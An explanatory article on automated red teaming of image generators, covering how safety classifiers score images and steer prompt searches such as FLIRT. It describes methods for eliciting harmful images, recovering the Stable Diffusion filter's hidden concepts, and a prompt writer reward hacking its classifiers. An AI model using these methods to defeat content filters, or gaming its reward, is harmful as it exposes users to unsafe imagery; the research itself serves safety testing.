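# Image safety classifiers as the reward signal in automated red teaming

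## How a classifier steers the search for harmful images

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3 or the image tool inside ChatGPT, produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Sometimes it produces something its makers did not want, such as nudity, gore, a scene of self-harm or a hateful caricature. Red teaming means looking for these failures on purpose, by trying prompts that might bring them out. People can do this by hand, but they are slow and expensive, and the work exposes them to a stream of disturbing pictures. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) argued for automation partly on these grounds in *FLIRT*, an early automated system for testing image generators.

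Automated red teaming uses two programs to test an image model or service, called the target generator. A prompt writer, usually a language model, proposes prompts, and a safety classifier labels or scores the resulting images for harm. Some safety classifiers are detectors, which are small models with a fixed purpose such as spotting nudity. Others are judges, which are general vision-language models that take in both images and text and follow a written description of what counts as harmful.

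In most of these systems, the classifier scores the images, and those scores also determine which prompts the prompt-writing language model imitates next. The scores are the search's only guide apart from what the language model has already learned and any examples a person supplied at the start.

### Once round the loop

The basic scheme comes from work on text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the chatbot's offensive answers. Work on images replaces the chatbot with an image generator and the text classifier with an image classifier.

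Suppose the aim is to find out whether a generator will produce violent images. The prompt writer produces a prompt from an instruction or a few examples. The target generator makes an image from the prompt, or more often several, since the same prompt gives different images with different random seeds. The safety classifier scores each image, say from 0 to 1. The search then reduces these scores to one number for the prompt, the reward, which it tries to increase. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), for instance, generates three images per prompt and keeps the highest score, because a single harmful image is enough to make a prompt worth following up. The search uses the reward to choose what to try next, and the loop may repeat thousands of times.

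One way to steer the search is to show the prompt writer its own best prompts and ask for more like them. Perez and colleagues drew these examples at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the answer was offensive and $T$ is a constant they set to 0.1. A question whose answer scored 0.9 was therefore $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as likely to serve as an example as one whose answer scored 0.1. A gap of 0.1 made a question 2.7 times as likely.

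Reinforcement learning steers the search more forcefully by adjusting the model that writes the prompts, so that prompts with a high reward become more probable. Perez and colleagues had to add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, because otherwise the prompt-writing model tends to repeat a single high-scoring output. Without feedback from the classifier to guide the prompts, the classifier labeled 3.7% of the chatbot's answers offensive. With reinforcement learning and the weakest penalty they tried, the figure passed 40%, and 78% of the questions contained the same word.

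A classifier can steer a search without scoring any images during it. *ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used three image detectors to select harmful pictures from a public gallery, then fine-tuned two models on the pictures and their prompts. One model rewrites prompts, and the other looks at the images and suggests changes. The detectors score images only after this exchange ends, but they still influence the search because they selected the examples both models were trained on. To guard against overfitting to these three detectors, *ART* added three others for the final evaluation, while keeping the original three.

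### Reward, measure and filter

A safety classifier can supply the reward during a search and measure success afterwards. A company can also run one inside its product as a deployed filter, which blocks a harmful image before the user sees it or blocks the prompt before an image is generated. The same classifier can fill two or all three of these roles, and the problems this causes depend on which roles it combines.

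When the same classifier supplies the reward and measures success, the search raises the same number that the researchers later report. If the classifier mistakes a certain kind of harmless image for a harmful one, the search moves towards such images, and the researchers then count them as successes.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, aimed to separate guidance from assessment, but the small vision-language model that guides their search, Gemma3-4B, is also one of the three classifiers used to measure success. Against the open generator FLUX, Gemma classifies 58.7% of attempts as successful. LlavaGuard, which was not used in the search, classifies 49.6% as successful, and Google's SafeSearch, which covers few kinds of harm, classifies 1.2% as successful. Three people also reviewed 220 prompt-image pairs for the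 researchers and judged 11% successful by majority vote.

These percentages do not measure quite the same thing. The automated count records a success if any one of three images is harmful, while people judged one image at a time. Adjusting for that could raise the human figure to 33% at most. People also had to decide whether the prompt looked innocent, which the automated count left to a text filter. Still, the classifiers probably account for a good part of the gap. Gemma's double role is less clearly to blame, because ART doesn't use Gemma during its search, yet its success rate on FLUX falls by a larger share when LlavaGuard does the counting, from 43.8% to 31.4%. More likely, both classifiers flag images more readily than people do, in which case swapping one for the other is a weak check because they can share the same mistakes.

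A different problem arises when the reward comes from the deployed filter. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that red teaming a language model adds little if the developer can already recognise failures automatically, because the developer can then filter them out. When an image filter supplies the reward, every success the search records is a picture the filter would have blocked, and the search misses any harmful image that the filter misses. The search still reveals something about the underlying generator, which is useful for open models because whoever runs the model can leave the filter off. Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion without its filter for a related reason. They wanted the model itself to be safer, so that it would depend less on such add-ons.

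The remaining combination, measure and filter, matters most to companies that assess their own products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test on 3,112 images generated from prompts designed to break the company's rules. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, marked 685 of them as violations. The image filter caught 598 of the 685, or 87.3%, and the image and prompt filters together caught 658. The filter and grader are separate, as they should be, but the 685 exclude any harmful image that the grader missed. If the grader and filter tend to miss the same things, the filter's true detection rate is lower than 87.3%, and these counts cannot reveal it. OpenAI does not disclose how closely the two are related.

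Kharlapenko and colleagues come closest to fully separating the reward, the filters and the confirmation of successes. In their main experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash supplies the reward, the filters belong to the services under test, and human annotators confirm the successes. However, one of those services is Google's own Nano Banana 2, whose filters are not public, so the reward model and those filters may be somewhat similar.

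### Counting the errors

The classifier flags an image when its score is above a chosen threshold. At any threshold, it can flag a harmless image (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). "Harmful" here means harmful according to human annotators, who do not always agree. In the test on FLUX, the 11% figure uses a majority vote among three annotators. It would be 2% if all three had to agree and 37% if one were enough.

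In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, 1% are harmful (the base rate). The classifier flags 80% of the harmful images (its recall) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged images are harmful, so the classifier's precision, the share of flagged images that are harmful, is about 14%. Counting every flagged image as harmful would give a harm rate of 5.75%, nearly six times the real rate.

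With base rate $b$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, precision is $bR / (bR + (1-b)F)$, so it depends strongly on the base rate. In OpenAI's test, 22% of the images were violations, and at that base rate the same imaginary classifier would reach a precision of 82%. A precision figure therefore means little without the mix of images it was measured on. OpenAI cautions that its test prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

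A harmful-image rate of about 1% is realistic for someone who tests a service from outside, with the filters on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that prompts designed to produce violations led to a harmful picture on the user's screen 1.09% of the time for one model and 1.41% for the other. The rest ended in a safe picture or a block. These figures also come from automated labels, which OpenAI warns may contain errors. For text, Casper and colleagues found that a classifier marked less than 1% of GPT-2-xl's unprompted sentences as toxic. As the target generator and its filters improve, false positives make up a larger share of what a search returns.

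Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering it, and they advise using a flawed classifier only to surface candidates for other classifiers or people to check. That is sound advice for a final list, but it helps less when the classifier supplies the reward, because usually nobody checks the candidates between rounds of the loop. Thresholds also matter for deployed filters. On a local test system, Kharlapenko and colleagues used the same image generator and the same OpenAI moderation model as the filter at two thresholds. A prompt writer trained against the lenient threshold of 0.85 succeeded with 13% of its images at that threshold, according to the judge, and with none at 0.05.

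Many studies count a prompt as successful if any of its images is flagged, which can further magnify the effect of false positives. With a false positive rate of 5% and five independent images per prompt, a harmless prompt would "succeed" 23% of the time. Li and colleagues measured a baseline by giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 ordinary captions from a collection of everyday photographs and generating five images per caption. Of the 248 captions that passed their text checks, 16 (6.5%) counted as successes, which they attributed mainly to the sensitivity of the detectors. Their own method scored 56% on the same generator, too far above the baseline to be explained by it, but the same baseline would matter much more for a method that reported 10%.

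### What a search does with the errors

How much to trust the results of such a search depends on how often the classifiers make mistakes, whether the search favors images they misclassify, and which harms it leaves out because nothing can score them.

Comparing a classifier's labels with human labels shows how often it errs, but it is hard to choose which images to compare, partly because the search keeps changing the mix of images. A detector may do well on photographs from the web but badly on generated images, or well on blatant cases but badly on the borderline ones that get past a company's filters.

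Whether the search seeks out the classifier's errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. In the example above, 86% of the flagged images are false alarms, so a prompt writer that learns from flagged images would at first learn mostly from mistakes. Random mistakes would do little harm, because a prompt that caused one false alarm would be no more likely than any other harmless prompt to cause the next. But real classifiers make mistakes on particular kinds of input, so a prompt that has caused one false alarm is likely to cause another.

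In an experiment on text, Casper and colleagues trained a prompt writer to make GPT-3 produce false statements, using classifiers trained on an existing set of true and false claims as the reward. The classifiers were right about three-quarters of the time on held-out claims from that set, but they were useless as a reward because the prompt writer learned to produce toxic nonsense, which they reliably labelled as false. The literature calls this reward hacking, where the reward rises without a rise in what it was meant to measure. The same procedure gave more sensible results after the researchers had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither, and trained new classifiers on those labels. A classifier's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

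A search can only pursue harms that its classifier scores. This last of the three concerns gets less attention, perhaps because it produces no wrong numbers. OpenAI's free moderation model returns a score for each of thirteen categories, but according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), only six of them apply to images, and all six concern sexual content, violence or self-harm. Hate and harassment are among the text-only categories. A search that used this model's scores as its reward could gradually raise its score by moving towards gore, but it would get no reward for a hateful caricature with no blood in it.

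## The detectors available by 2023 and how each scores an image

In 2023, researchers could use existing detectors to score generated images automatically. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) later tested five popular ones: NudeNet, Q16, the Stable Diffusion safety checker, a detector from the dataset organisation LAION, and a classifier with five separate outputs from an earlier study of unsafe generated images. Each turns an image into a number or a label in a different way.

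All five detectors except NudeNet rely on CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in a common form.

### NudeNet

notAI-tech's *NudeNet* is a free software package for finding nudity in pictures and covering it up. Version 2 contains two separate models, which notAI-tech calls the classifier and the detector. The names are confusing, because both are detectors in the wider sense.

The NudeNet classifier takes a whole image and returns two probabilities, "safe" and "unsafe", where unsafe means sexually explicit. It does not identify which part of the image led to the result. Qu and colleagues tested this classifier, which uses Xception, an image-recognition network older than CLIP, trained on labelled examples of explicit and harmless pictures. They list the training images as "real-world", meaning that no AI generator made them. The categories include drawings, hentai (explicit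 Japanese-style cartoons), and pornographic, "sexy" and neutral pictures.

The NudeNet detector looks for body parts. It draws a box around each one it finds and attaches a label and a score between 0 and 1. For the first version, volunteers labelled 12,000 images. For the second, notAI-tech used 160,000 images with automatic labels, derived partly from heat maps that mark the regions behind a classifier's verdict. A blind spot in that classifier could therefore carry over to the detector. (*UnsafeBench* assigns the 160,000 images to the NudeNet classifier, but notAI-tech's own notes assign them to the detector.)

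The documentation for version 3.4.2 of notAI-tech's *NudeNet* covers only the detector, which now uses YOLOv8, a general-purpose model for locating objects. The detector has 18 labels. Seven body parts have separate labels for exposed and covered: female genitalia, female breasts, buttocks, anus, belly, feet and armpits. Male genitalia and male breasts have only an "exposed" label, and the last two labels are "female face" and "male face". The version 2 detector had 16 of these labels, without covered anus and covered armpits. A reduced "base" model had six, all for exposed parts: the belly, the buttocks, and the breasts and genitalia of each sex.

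Most of these labels do not describe anything harmful. In one sample output from the documentation, the detector finds an exposed belly with a score of 0.80 and a female face with a score of 0.79. Users have to decide which labels count and how to reduce a list of boxes to one number, for instance by taking the highest score among those labels.

The choice of which NudeNet labels count as nudity can matter as much as the model itself. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a study of how to make Stable Diffusion produce fewer offensive images, counted only exposed genitalia and let other provocative images pass. Another study using NudeNet on the same pictures could report a much higher rate of nudity if it also counted exposed breasts and buttocks.

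### CLIP embeddings and Q16

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two networks together on more than 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. The networks learned to match each image in a batch with its own text, which pushed the image's embedding towards that of its caption and away from those of the other captions. The embedding of a horse photograph therefore ends up near that of the phrase "a photo of a horse", even if nobody trained the model specifically to recognise horses.

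The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. If $E(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $v$ is another vector of the same length, then

$$s(x, v) = \frac{E(x) \cdot v}{\lVert E(x) \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator divides out their lengths, so the result depends only on their directions and lies between −1 and 1.

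Even a well-matched image and caption tend to score far below 1. When LAION collected English image-caption pairs for its largest dataset, it kept those with a similarity above 0.28, measured with one of the smaller CLIP models. The thresholds of around 0.2 in the Stable Diffusion safety checker are therefore stricter than they look.

CLIP can act as a rough classifier without further training. The user writes a caption for each class and assigns the image to the class with the nearest caption. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, started this way, with sentences such as "This image is about something positive". They tried several pairs of opposites, including moral/immoral and praiseworthy/blameworthy. Positive/negative worked best, but handwritten sentences still did poorly on one of the two classes.

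Their detector, Q16, replaces the two sentences with two learned vectors. Training starts from the sentences' embeddings and adjusts them until they separate a set of labelled images as well as possible, while CLIP stays unchanged. The resulting vectors no longer correspond to readable text, though the literature still calls them prompts. With the larger CLIP model that the published code uses by default, each vector has 768 entries, so Q16 adds only 1,536 numbers to CLIP. This may help to explain why Q16 needed only 60 training images to exceed 90% accuracy on photographs from the same collection.

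Call the learned vectors $v_-$ for inappropriate and $v_+$ for acceptable. Q16's score for an image is

$$q(x) = \frac{e^{s(x, v_-)}}{e^{s(x, v_-)} + e^{s(x, v_+)}}$$

and it flags the image when $q(x) > 0.5$, which happens exactly when the image is closer to $v_-$ than to $v_+$.

The label depends only on which similarity is larger, but the score also depends on how the similarities are scaled. If they are 0.25 and 0.22, the formula gives 0.507. CLIP code commonly multiplies similarities by 100 first, which raises the score for the same image to 0.95. The scaling doesn't matter to someone who only counts flagged images, but in a search that uses the score as its reward, it determines how much more reward a slightly "worse" image gets than another.

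The labelled images come from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which contains 2,941 photographs covering more than 50 concepts, including harm, inequality, degradation and exploitation. In studies conducted in the United States, 2,716 people rated the photographs on a scale from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 images with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 with an average above 3.5 as acceptable.

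That leaves out 1,267 images, or 43% of the collection, which the raters found neither good nor bad. Q16 has no output for "neither", so it must put every neutral image in one of two classes, although its training data included no such images. Most images that a generator produces from harmless prompts are presumably neutral.

Q16 also exists in more than one version. For the main experiments in their paper, Schramowski and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model than the one in their code. When they applied the detector to large datasets, they retrained the vectors with a stricter cut-off of 1.5 for inappropriate images, because this gave a more reliable classifier. If a study doesn't say which version of Q16 it used, readers can't be entirely sure what it measured.

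*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a list of questions for dataset makers to answer in writing. Q16 is named after the sixteenth, which asks about data that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Schramowski and colleagues built Q16 to find candidate images because nobody can check a million images by hand. A second model then writes captions for the candidates, and the dataset's makers review the result. The researchers set Q16 to err on the side of flagging too much, and they advised against simply deleting what it flagged.

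Q16 flagged 40,501 (3%) of the roughly 1.33 million images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of objects and animals. The classes with the most flagged images were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but it also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. It found scenes of torture, Nazi symbols and degrading pictures of women too, some of which an earlier manual survey had missed. A person writing a datasheet can easily accept a few hundred spiders in exchange for those finds. If the score becomes a reward, however, a picture of a spider receives the same reward as a picture of a crime scene when both are equally close to $v_-$.

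### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker, a filter that blacks out images it classifies as explicit. The developers added it three days before the model's public release in August 2022 and did not document how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked this out from the code and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

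The checker computes the CLIP embedding of the generated image, then computes that embedding's cosine similarity to 17 fixed vectors. Each vector is the text embedding of a word or short phrase that the developers wanted to block, and each has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. The checker blocks the image if its similarity to any vector exceeds that vector's threshold.

Three further vectors stand for what the code calls "special care" concepts. An image that matches one of them is not blocked for that reason alone. Instead, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. Writing $c_i$ for the 17 blocked concepts and $t_i$ for their thresholds, the rule is to block the image if

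$$s(x, c_i) > t_i - a \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

where $a$ is 0.01 if the image matches a special-care concept and 0 otherwise. An image with a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19 would normally pass, but the checker would block it if it also matched a special-care concept. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the two values of $a$ the wrong way round. The paper's main text and a copy of the code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* both have the stricter rule apply when there is a match.)

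This explains why sources disagree about the number of concepts. Rando and colleagues count 17 blocked concepts, as does Boykis (2022) in a blog post. Qu and colleagues count 20 by including the three special-care concepts, and they say the checker blocks an image that comes too close to any of the 20. Seventeen is the better figure for what the checker blocks, because all three special-care concepts refer to children, and an ordinary picture of a child at a playground should pass.

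The code contains the 20 vectors but not the words behind them, which the developers said they left out to spare users the explicit language. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, a method for cracking a scrambled password by scrambling many likely passwords and looking for a match. They ran lists of common English words, swear words, body parts and forum names through the same CLIP text encoder and compared the results with the 20 vectors. A similarity of 1 meant they had found the word. For phrases, they combined the single words that came closest. The computation took about a minute on one graphics card.

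Rando and colleagues identified 15 of the 17 blocked concepts exactly and had close guesses for the other two. After publishing, they learned that one of LAION's code repositories already contained a list of the concepts, which confirmed their results. All 17 concern nudity or sex rather than violence or gore, and when they prompted Stable Diffusion for violent scenes, the checker did not block the images.

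Because the checker compares whole images with words, it inherits the associations CLIP learned from the web. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked eight of them, although none was explicit. It blocked none when the same prompt used Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. The test was small, but it is a clear case of systematic error.

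The checker normally outputs a yes or a no for each image. Someone who has the code can also get a graded score by reading how far each similarity lies above or below its threshold. The code includes a setting that shifts all the thresholds together, with a comment warning that a stronger filter will block more harmless images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* did not use the checker for measurement because of its high false positive rate, though the paper still considers it suitable for warning users and hiding potentially inappropriate pictures. A measurement would count each false positive as a harmful image, whereas the user of a filter would only lose one picture.

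### Two detectors that add a small network to CLIP

Q16 and the safety checker compare an image's embedding with fixed vectors. The other two detectors feed the embedding into a small neural network trained to score the image.

LAION, which compiles open datasets of images and captions from the web, built its detector to tag sexual content in its own data. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on its dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, says LAION wanted to avoid commercial tools to keep everything open source. It had already computed CLIP embeddings for the whole dataset, and a small network that takes those embeddings as input needs little compute, even when run billions of times.

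To gather its training images, LAION wrote keywords for five categories (neutral, drawing, porn, hentai and sexy) and searched an earlier LAION dataset for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of the keywords. It then added paintings and cartoon images from two other collections, for a total of about 682,000 images. The neutral and drawing categories made up 60% of the images and counted as safe, while the other three counted as unsafe.

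CLIP did most of the labelling. If CLIP places some harmless pictures near the word "porn", those pictures enter the training set as pornography, and the small network learns to flag others like them. People did check LAION's test images. The paper's main error figures, including a detection rate of 96%, are for an earlier model that did not use CLIP and has since been replaced by LAION.

The finished detector returns one number, which NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, a version of the detector in a tool for filtering training data, describes as ranging from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. This score is the most convenient of these outputs to use as a reward, because it needs no choice of labels and can rise gradually. LAION itself warned that the tags were imperfect and that nobody should rely on them to produce a truly safe dataset.

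The multi-headed classifier comes from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), an earlier study by Qu, Shen and others of how often image generators produce unsafe pictures. It is the only one of the five detectors that was trained on generated images. The researchers labelled 800 of these and trained the classifier on 480. The classifier passes an image's CLIP embedding to five separate two-layer networks, or "heads", one each for sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. Each head gives its own answer, so the output shows the kind of harm, and one image can belong to several categories.

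One advantage of this design over a single score is that a researcher can reward the violence head alone, or check whether a search has drifted from one category into another. But 480 images are few for learning to recognise five kinds of harm, especially hateful imagery, where a small symbol may determine whether an image is hateful. The categories also depend partly on Q16, because the researchers derived them by grouping generated images that Q16 had flagged. A kind of harm that Q16 usually missed was therefore unlikely to get its own head.

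### One image, two scores

Suppose a generator produces a picture of a wounded man lying in the street with his shirt torn open. The numbers here are invented, but the calculations are the ones described above.

Q16 flags the picture because its similarity to the "inappropriate" vector (0.25) is higher than its similarity to the "acceptable" vector (0.22). NudeNet returns two boxes, a male face with a score of 0.81 and an exposed belly with a score of 0.74. *Safe Latent Diffusion* counts only exposed genitalia, so the picture's NudeNet score under that rule is 0.

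Both detectors are correct. Q16 estimates whether people would rate the picture as morally negative, and they probably would. NudeNet locates body parts, and it has done so accurately. The two results conflict only if both scores are labelled "harmfulness".

A third researcher might count all six labels of NudeNet's base model. The picture would then score 0.74 because of the exposed belly, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would be classified as harmful. This matches Q16's result, but NudeNet's score has nothing to do with the man's injuries.

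Used as rewards, Q16 and NudeNet would steer a search differently. With Q16, the prompt writer would learn that pictures of wounded people score well and would request more of them. If NudeNet counted only genitalia, such a picture would score no higher than a harmless one, so the reward would not encourage more like it. If NudeNet counted the six labels, the prompt writer could raise its reward by asking for more bare skin and leaving out the wound.

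Q16 does poorly on explicit nudes because SMID contains little or no pornography. NudeNet was made for such images, so *Safe Latent Diffusion* used both detectors and counted an image as inappropriate if either flagged it. This covers more kinds of harm but also produces the false positives of both.

### What each detector was built for

Four of the five detectors start from a CLIP embedding, so using several of them gives less independent confirmation than the same number of unrelated detectors would. If CLIP gives a harmless image a misleading embedding, all four may misclassify it. NudeNet doesn't use CLIP, but it detects only nudity.

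The five detectors differ more in their original purposes than in their designs, and none was built to be optimised against. The multi-headed classifier comes closest to red teaming because it was built to measure the output of image generators. But its makers applied it to images from a fixed set of prompts, which nobody was adjusting to raise its score. The other four were meant for pictures from the web or for the output of ordinary users.

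| Detector | Backbone | Training data | Output | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Xception (classifier), YOLOv8 (current detector) | Explicit, suggestive and neutral pictures, including drawings | Probabilities of safe and unsafe, or labelled boxes with scores | Finding and covering nudity |
| Q16 | CLIP | SMID photographs with moral ratings | Inappropriate or acceptable, from two similarities | Helping people document datasets |
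| Stable Diffusion safety checker | CLIP | No known training of its own; 17 blocked and 3 special-care concepts | Block or pass | Hiding explicit images from users |
| LAION detector | CLIP | Web images that CLIP matched to keywords, plus paintings and cartoons | One score from 0 to 1 | Tagging sexual images in a dataset |
| Multi-headed classifier | CLIP | 480 of 800 labelled generated images | Five separate answers, one per category | Measuring unsafe output of image generators |

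## Detectors become the measure and then the reward, 2022–2023

*Safe Latent Diffusion* used Q16 and NudeNet together to measure how often Stable Diffusion produces inappropriate images. In 2023, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon adopted this measure for *FLIRT* and also used the two detectors' scores as the reward. The detectors therefore influenced both which prompts the search tried and how many counted as successes.

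### A fixed set of prompts

The measurement in *Safe Latent Diffusion* uses a set of 4,703 prompts called Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P. Stable Diffusion users wrote the prompts, and the researchers found them through Lexica, a searchable collection of prompts and the images they produced. The researchers searched for 26 keywords covering seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took the prompts behind the top 250 images for each keyword and removed duplicates.

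Lexica finds images by comparing their CLIP embeddings with that of the search term. A prompt therefore got into I2P because CLIP placed its picture near a word such as "violence", regardless of the prompt's wording. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Q16 also relies on CLIP, so if CLIP associates some harmless kind of picture with violence, such pictures are more likely both to enter the test set and to trigger Q16.

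The researchers generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. By this measure, 39% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were inappropriate, with category rates ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. The paper's safety method steers the generator away from a written list of unwanted concepts while it produces the image. At the method's four strength settings, from weakest to strongest, the rate fell to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%.

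### What the "either" rule does to false positives

Counting an image if either detector flags it covers more kinds of harm, at the price of more false positives. Suppose Q16 wrongly flags a share $F_Q$ of harmless images, NudeNet wrongly flags a share $F_N$, and both wrongly flag a share $F_{QN}$. The combined false positive rate is

$$F_{\text{either}} = F_Q + F_N - F_{QN}$$

With invented rates of 9% for Q16 and 3% for NudeNet, the combined rate is 12% if the detectors never make the same mistake, 11.7% if their mistakes are independent, and 9% if Q16 makes all of NudeNet's mistakes too. The combined rate can't be lower than the worse detector's rate, and adding another detector can't lower it.

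*Safe Latent Diffusion* estimates the detectors' combined false-positive rate as roughly the share of images still flagged at the strongest setting, which was 9% overall and between 6% and 14% by category. This assumes that the setting removes nearly everything inappropriate, so that most of the remaining flags are probably mistakes. The researchers did not count the mistakes, but they did notice that Q16 tends to flag images whose worst content has already been removed.

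If the false positive rate is 9% and the detectors miss nothing, about 33% of Stable Diffusion's I2P images were truly inappropriate, compared with the 39% flagged, and 85% of the flags were correct. At the second-strongest setting, with 13% of images flagged, only about 4% would be truly inappropriate and two in three flags would be wrong. The comparison between settings still holds, because a constant false positive rate can't produce a fall from 39% to 13%, but the absolute rates at the low end are much less informative.

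I2P was also a fixed list of prompts. Nobody rewrote them to score higher on Q16 or NudeNet, so a false positive inflated the count of unsafe images but did not affect which prompts were tested next.

### The loop in FLIRT

*FLIRT* (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming) uses GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write prompts. "In-context" means that the model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without being changed itself. GPT-Neo receives an instruction and four example prompts, and it produces a similar new prompt. The target generator makes an image from this prompt, and Q16 and NudeNet score the image. If either score is above 0.5, the prompt counts as a success and may replace one of the four examples.

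The instruction stays the same throughout. People write the first four examples, called seed prompts, which in the main experiments are direct requests for nudity and violence.

Mehrabi and colleagues compared four rules for updating the examples:

- First in, first out (FIFO): the new prompt joins the end of the list and the oldest example drops out. After four successes, none of the human-written examples remains, so the search can drift away from its original aim.
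- Last in, first out (LIFO): the new prompt replaces only the most recent example. The other three seed prompts stay for the whole run and keep the search close to them.
- Scoring: the new prompt can replace any of the four examples, provided this raises the total score of the list.
- Scoring-LIFO: the new prompt can replace only the most recent example, and only if this raises the total. If four iterations pass without a change, the search makes the replacement anyway.

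For a list of examples $X = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$, here with $m = 4$, the total score is a weighted sum of objectives:

$$\text{Score}(X) = \sum_i \lambda_i O_i(X)$$

The main experiments use a single objective, which adds up the two detectors' probabilities for the image made from each example:

$$O_{AE}(X) = \sum_{l=1}^{m} \big[\text{NudeNet}(x_l) + \text{Q16}(x_l)\big]$$

After each success, the scoring rule compares the current list with the four lists made by putting the new prompt in each position, and keeps the best of the five. Because this objective is a sum over the examples, the same result can be reached more quickly by replacing the lowest-scoring example if the new prompt scores higher.

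Here is one such step with invented scores.

| Current example | NudeNet | Q16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.43 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The scores on the list total 4.20. GPT-Neo writes a new prompt, and the resulting image scores 0.02 on NudeNet and 0.81 on Q16. The Q16 score is above 0.5, so the prompt is a success. Its sum of 0.83 is higher than C's 0.72, so it replaces C and the total rises to 4.31. The next prompt's image scores 0.55 on NudeNet and 0.20 on Q16. That prompt is also a success, but its sum of 0.75 is lower than that of every example on the list, so the list doesn't change.

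Adding the two scores favours pictures that trigger both detectors. Example B, with strong nudity and a middling Q16 score, ranks well above example A, which has a much higher Q16 score. A violent picture without nudity can score little more than 1, however extreme the violence.

The shortcut also stores each example's score, which comes from a single image. Suppose the 0.81 in the example was a mistake, and the picture showed a large spider. GPT-Neo would keep imitating a request for a spider until that prompt had the lowest score of the four and a new prompt scored higher.

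### What 85.2% counts

Mehrabi and colleagues ran each rule for 1,000 iterations with each of three sets of seed prompts. Their baseline was the method of Perez and colleagues. It first generated 1,000 prompts from the instruction alone, then another 1,000 with examples drawn from the first batch. The examples were drawn at random, with a strong preference for those with a high sum of the two detectors' probabilities.

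The table gives averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Success is the success rate measured by the classifier, and spread is the standard deviation across the three seed sets. The last column is calculated from the success rate and the share of unique prompts, assuming that share counts the different prompts among the 1,000.

| Method | Success | Spread | Unique prompts | Different successful prompts per 1,000 |
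|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 85.2% | 13.5 | 57.1% | 423 to 571 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 69.7% | 17.9 | 97.3% | 670 to 697 |
| LIFO | 63.1% | 26.7 | 94.2% | 573 to 631 |
| FIFO | 54.2% | 8.9 | 40.3% | at most 403 |
| Baseline | 33.6% | 14.2 | 97.8% | 314 to 336 |

The scoring rule has by far the highest success rate, 15 points above Scoring-LIFO's, but it often repeats prompts. It found at most 571 different prompts that worked, while Scoring-LIFO found at least 670, so Scoring-LIFO did better for someone who wants a varied list of failures to fix.

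In another experiment, a different language model, BLOOM, wrote the prompts, and the target was the weakest version of the safer generator. The prompts succeeded 86.6% of the time, but only 3.9% were unique, so about 870 successes came from no more than 39 different prompts.

Mehrabi and colleagues noticed this problem and tried adding a second objective that rewards variety:

$$O_{Div}(X) = \sum_{l=1}^{m} \sum_{j=l+1}^{m} \big(1 - \text{Sim}(x_l, x_j)\big)$$

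Here $\text{Sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two prompts. Raising the weight on this objective produced more varied prompts and a lower success rate.

The gap between 85.2% and 33.6% also overstates what the feedback contributes. The baseline never sees a human-written example, which the researchers say partly explains its weak results. The human-written seed prompts probably account for a good share of the scoring rule's results, since its success rate was a little over 40% when all four seeds were harmless and over 90% when two were harmful.

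The success rate is also a poor measure of how unsafe a generator is. On I2P, the medium setting of the safer generator cut the share of flagged images from 39% to 19%. Under the scoring rule, the same setting had a success rate of 90.8%, higher than that of the unprotected model, with 30.8% unique prompts. Once a search finds one prompt that works, it can keep generating close copies, each of which counts as another success.

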